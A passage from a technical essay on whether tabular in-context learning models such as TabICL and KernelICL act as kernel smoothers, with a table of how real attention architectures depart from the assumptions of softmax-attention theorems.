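The experiment doesn't show that TabICL was already a kernel smoother, because the training labels enter the network before the final embeddings. The attention layers can work out the answer by any method and store it in the test row's embedding, so that the kernel only has to find training rows of the same class. With two equally common classes, such a lookup would use half the rows. The best weights were spread over more than a quarter of the rows, which looks more like this kind of lookup than like a small neighbourhood of similar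 cases. *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), a later workshop version, claims only "prediction-layer inspectability", which the experiment supports.

KernelICL's embeddings seem to capture relevant similarity. On a diabetes dataset, the five nearest neighbours in the embeddings were closer to the patient in glucose and body mass index than the five chosen from the raw features, and farther in skin thickness and insulin. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 75.3%, or ten more correct predictions among 154 patients. KernelICL has to find the relevant directions for each new table, whereas the single heads of Collins and colleagues learned to ignore irrelevant directions shared by all their training tasks.

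Choosing the kernel's width for each dataset by cross-validation, which a trained softmax head can't do, raised the Gaussian version's accuracy only from 82.81% to 82.87%. One likely reason is that the embeddings already depend on the whole dataset, so the network can adjust the effective window by moving them closer together or farther apart, even with a fixed kernel width.

### Where the architectures depart from the theorems

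The theorems about softmax attention assume one vector per example, scores that depend only on the inputs, and usually a single head. The next table lists how deployed models differ.

| Difference | Condition it breaks | Condition it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Scales that grow without limit, as in the nearest-neighbour proofs | Vectors of equal length, for which softmax weights depend on distance |
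| Learned embeddings | Gaussian or evenly spread inputs; scores independent of the labels | Labels that vary smoothly and depend on few directions |
| Position information and causal masks | Predictions that ignore the order of the examples | An input and its label in one token, after a head has copied one to the other |
| Several heads | Positive weights on all labels | Gradient steps on linear tasks, through opposite heads |
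| Many layers | Values that are the original labels; a window fixed in advance | Corrections to earlier errors, as in functional gradient descent |
| Text in place of vectors | One vector per example; closeness in value as closeness in score | – |
| Training on next words | Weights that are optimal for regression tasks | – |

Layer normalization only partly restores equal lengths. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by its own key matrix, which can lengthen some and shorten others. The attention weights then again favour some examples regardless of the query, unless the key-query matrix is close to a multiple of the identity or happens to undo a stretch in the embeddings.

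Even plain numbers are harder to smooth over when they are written as text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, each number was a pair of digit tokens, so 39 and 40 shared no digits despite being close in value. A model has to represent them as close together before any attention head can smooth over them.

Tabular models avoid the last two problems in the table. They receive numerical features, are trained on prediction tasks, and use attention that treats the labelled rows as an unordered set. But they still have many heads and layers, and their embeddings mix inputs with labels. The theorems about a single head therefore apply most directly to KernelICL's last layer, which is a kernel smoother by design.
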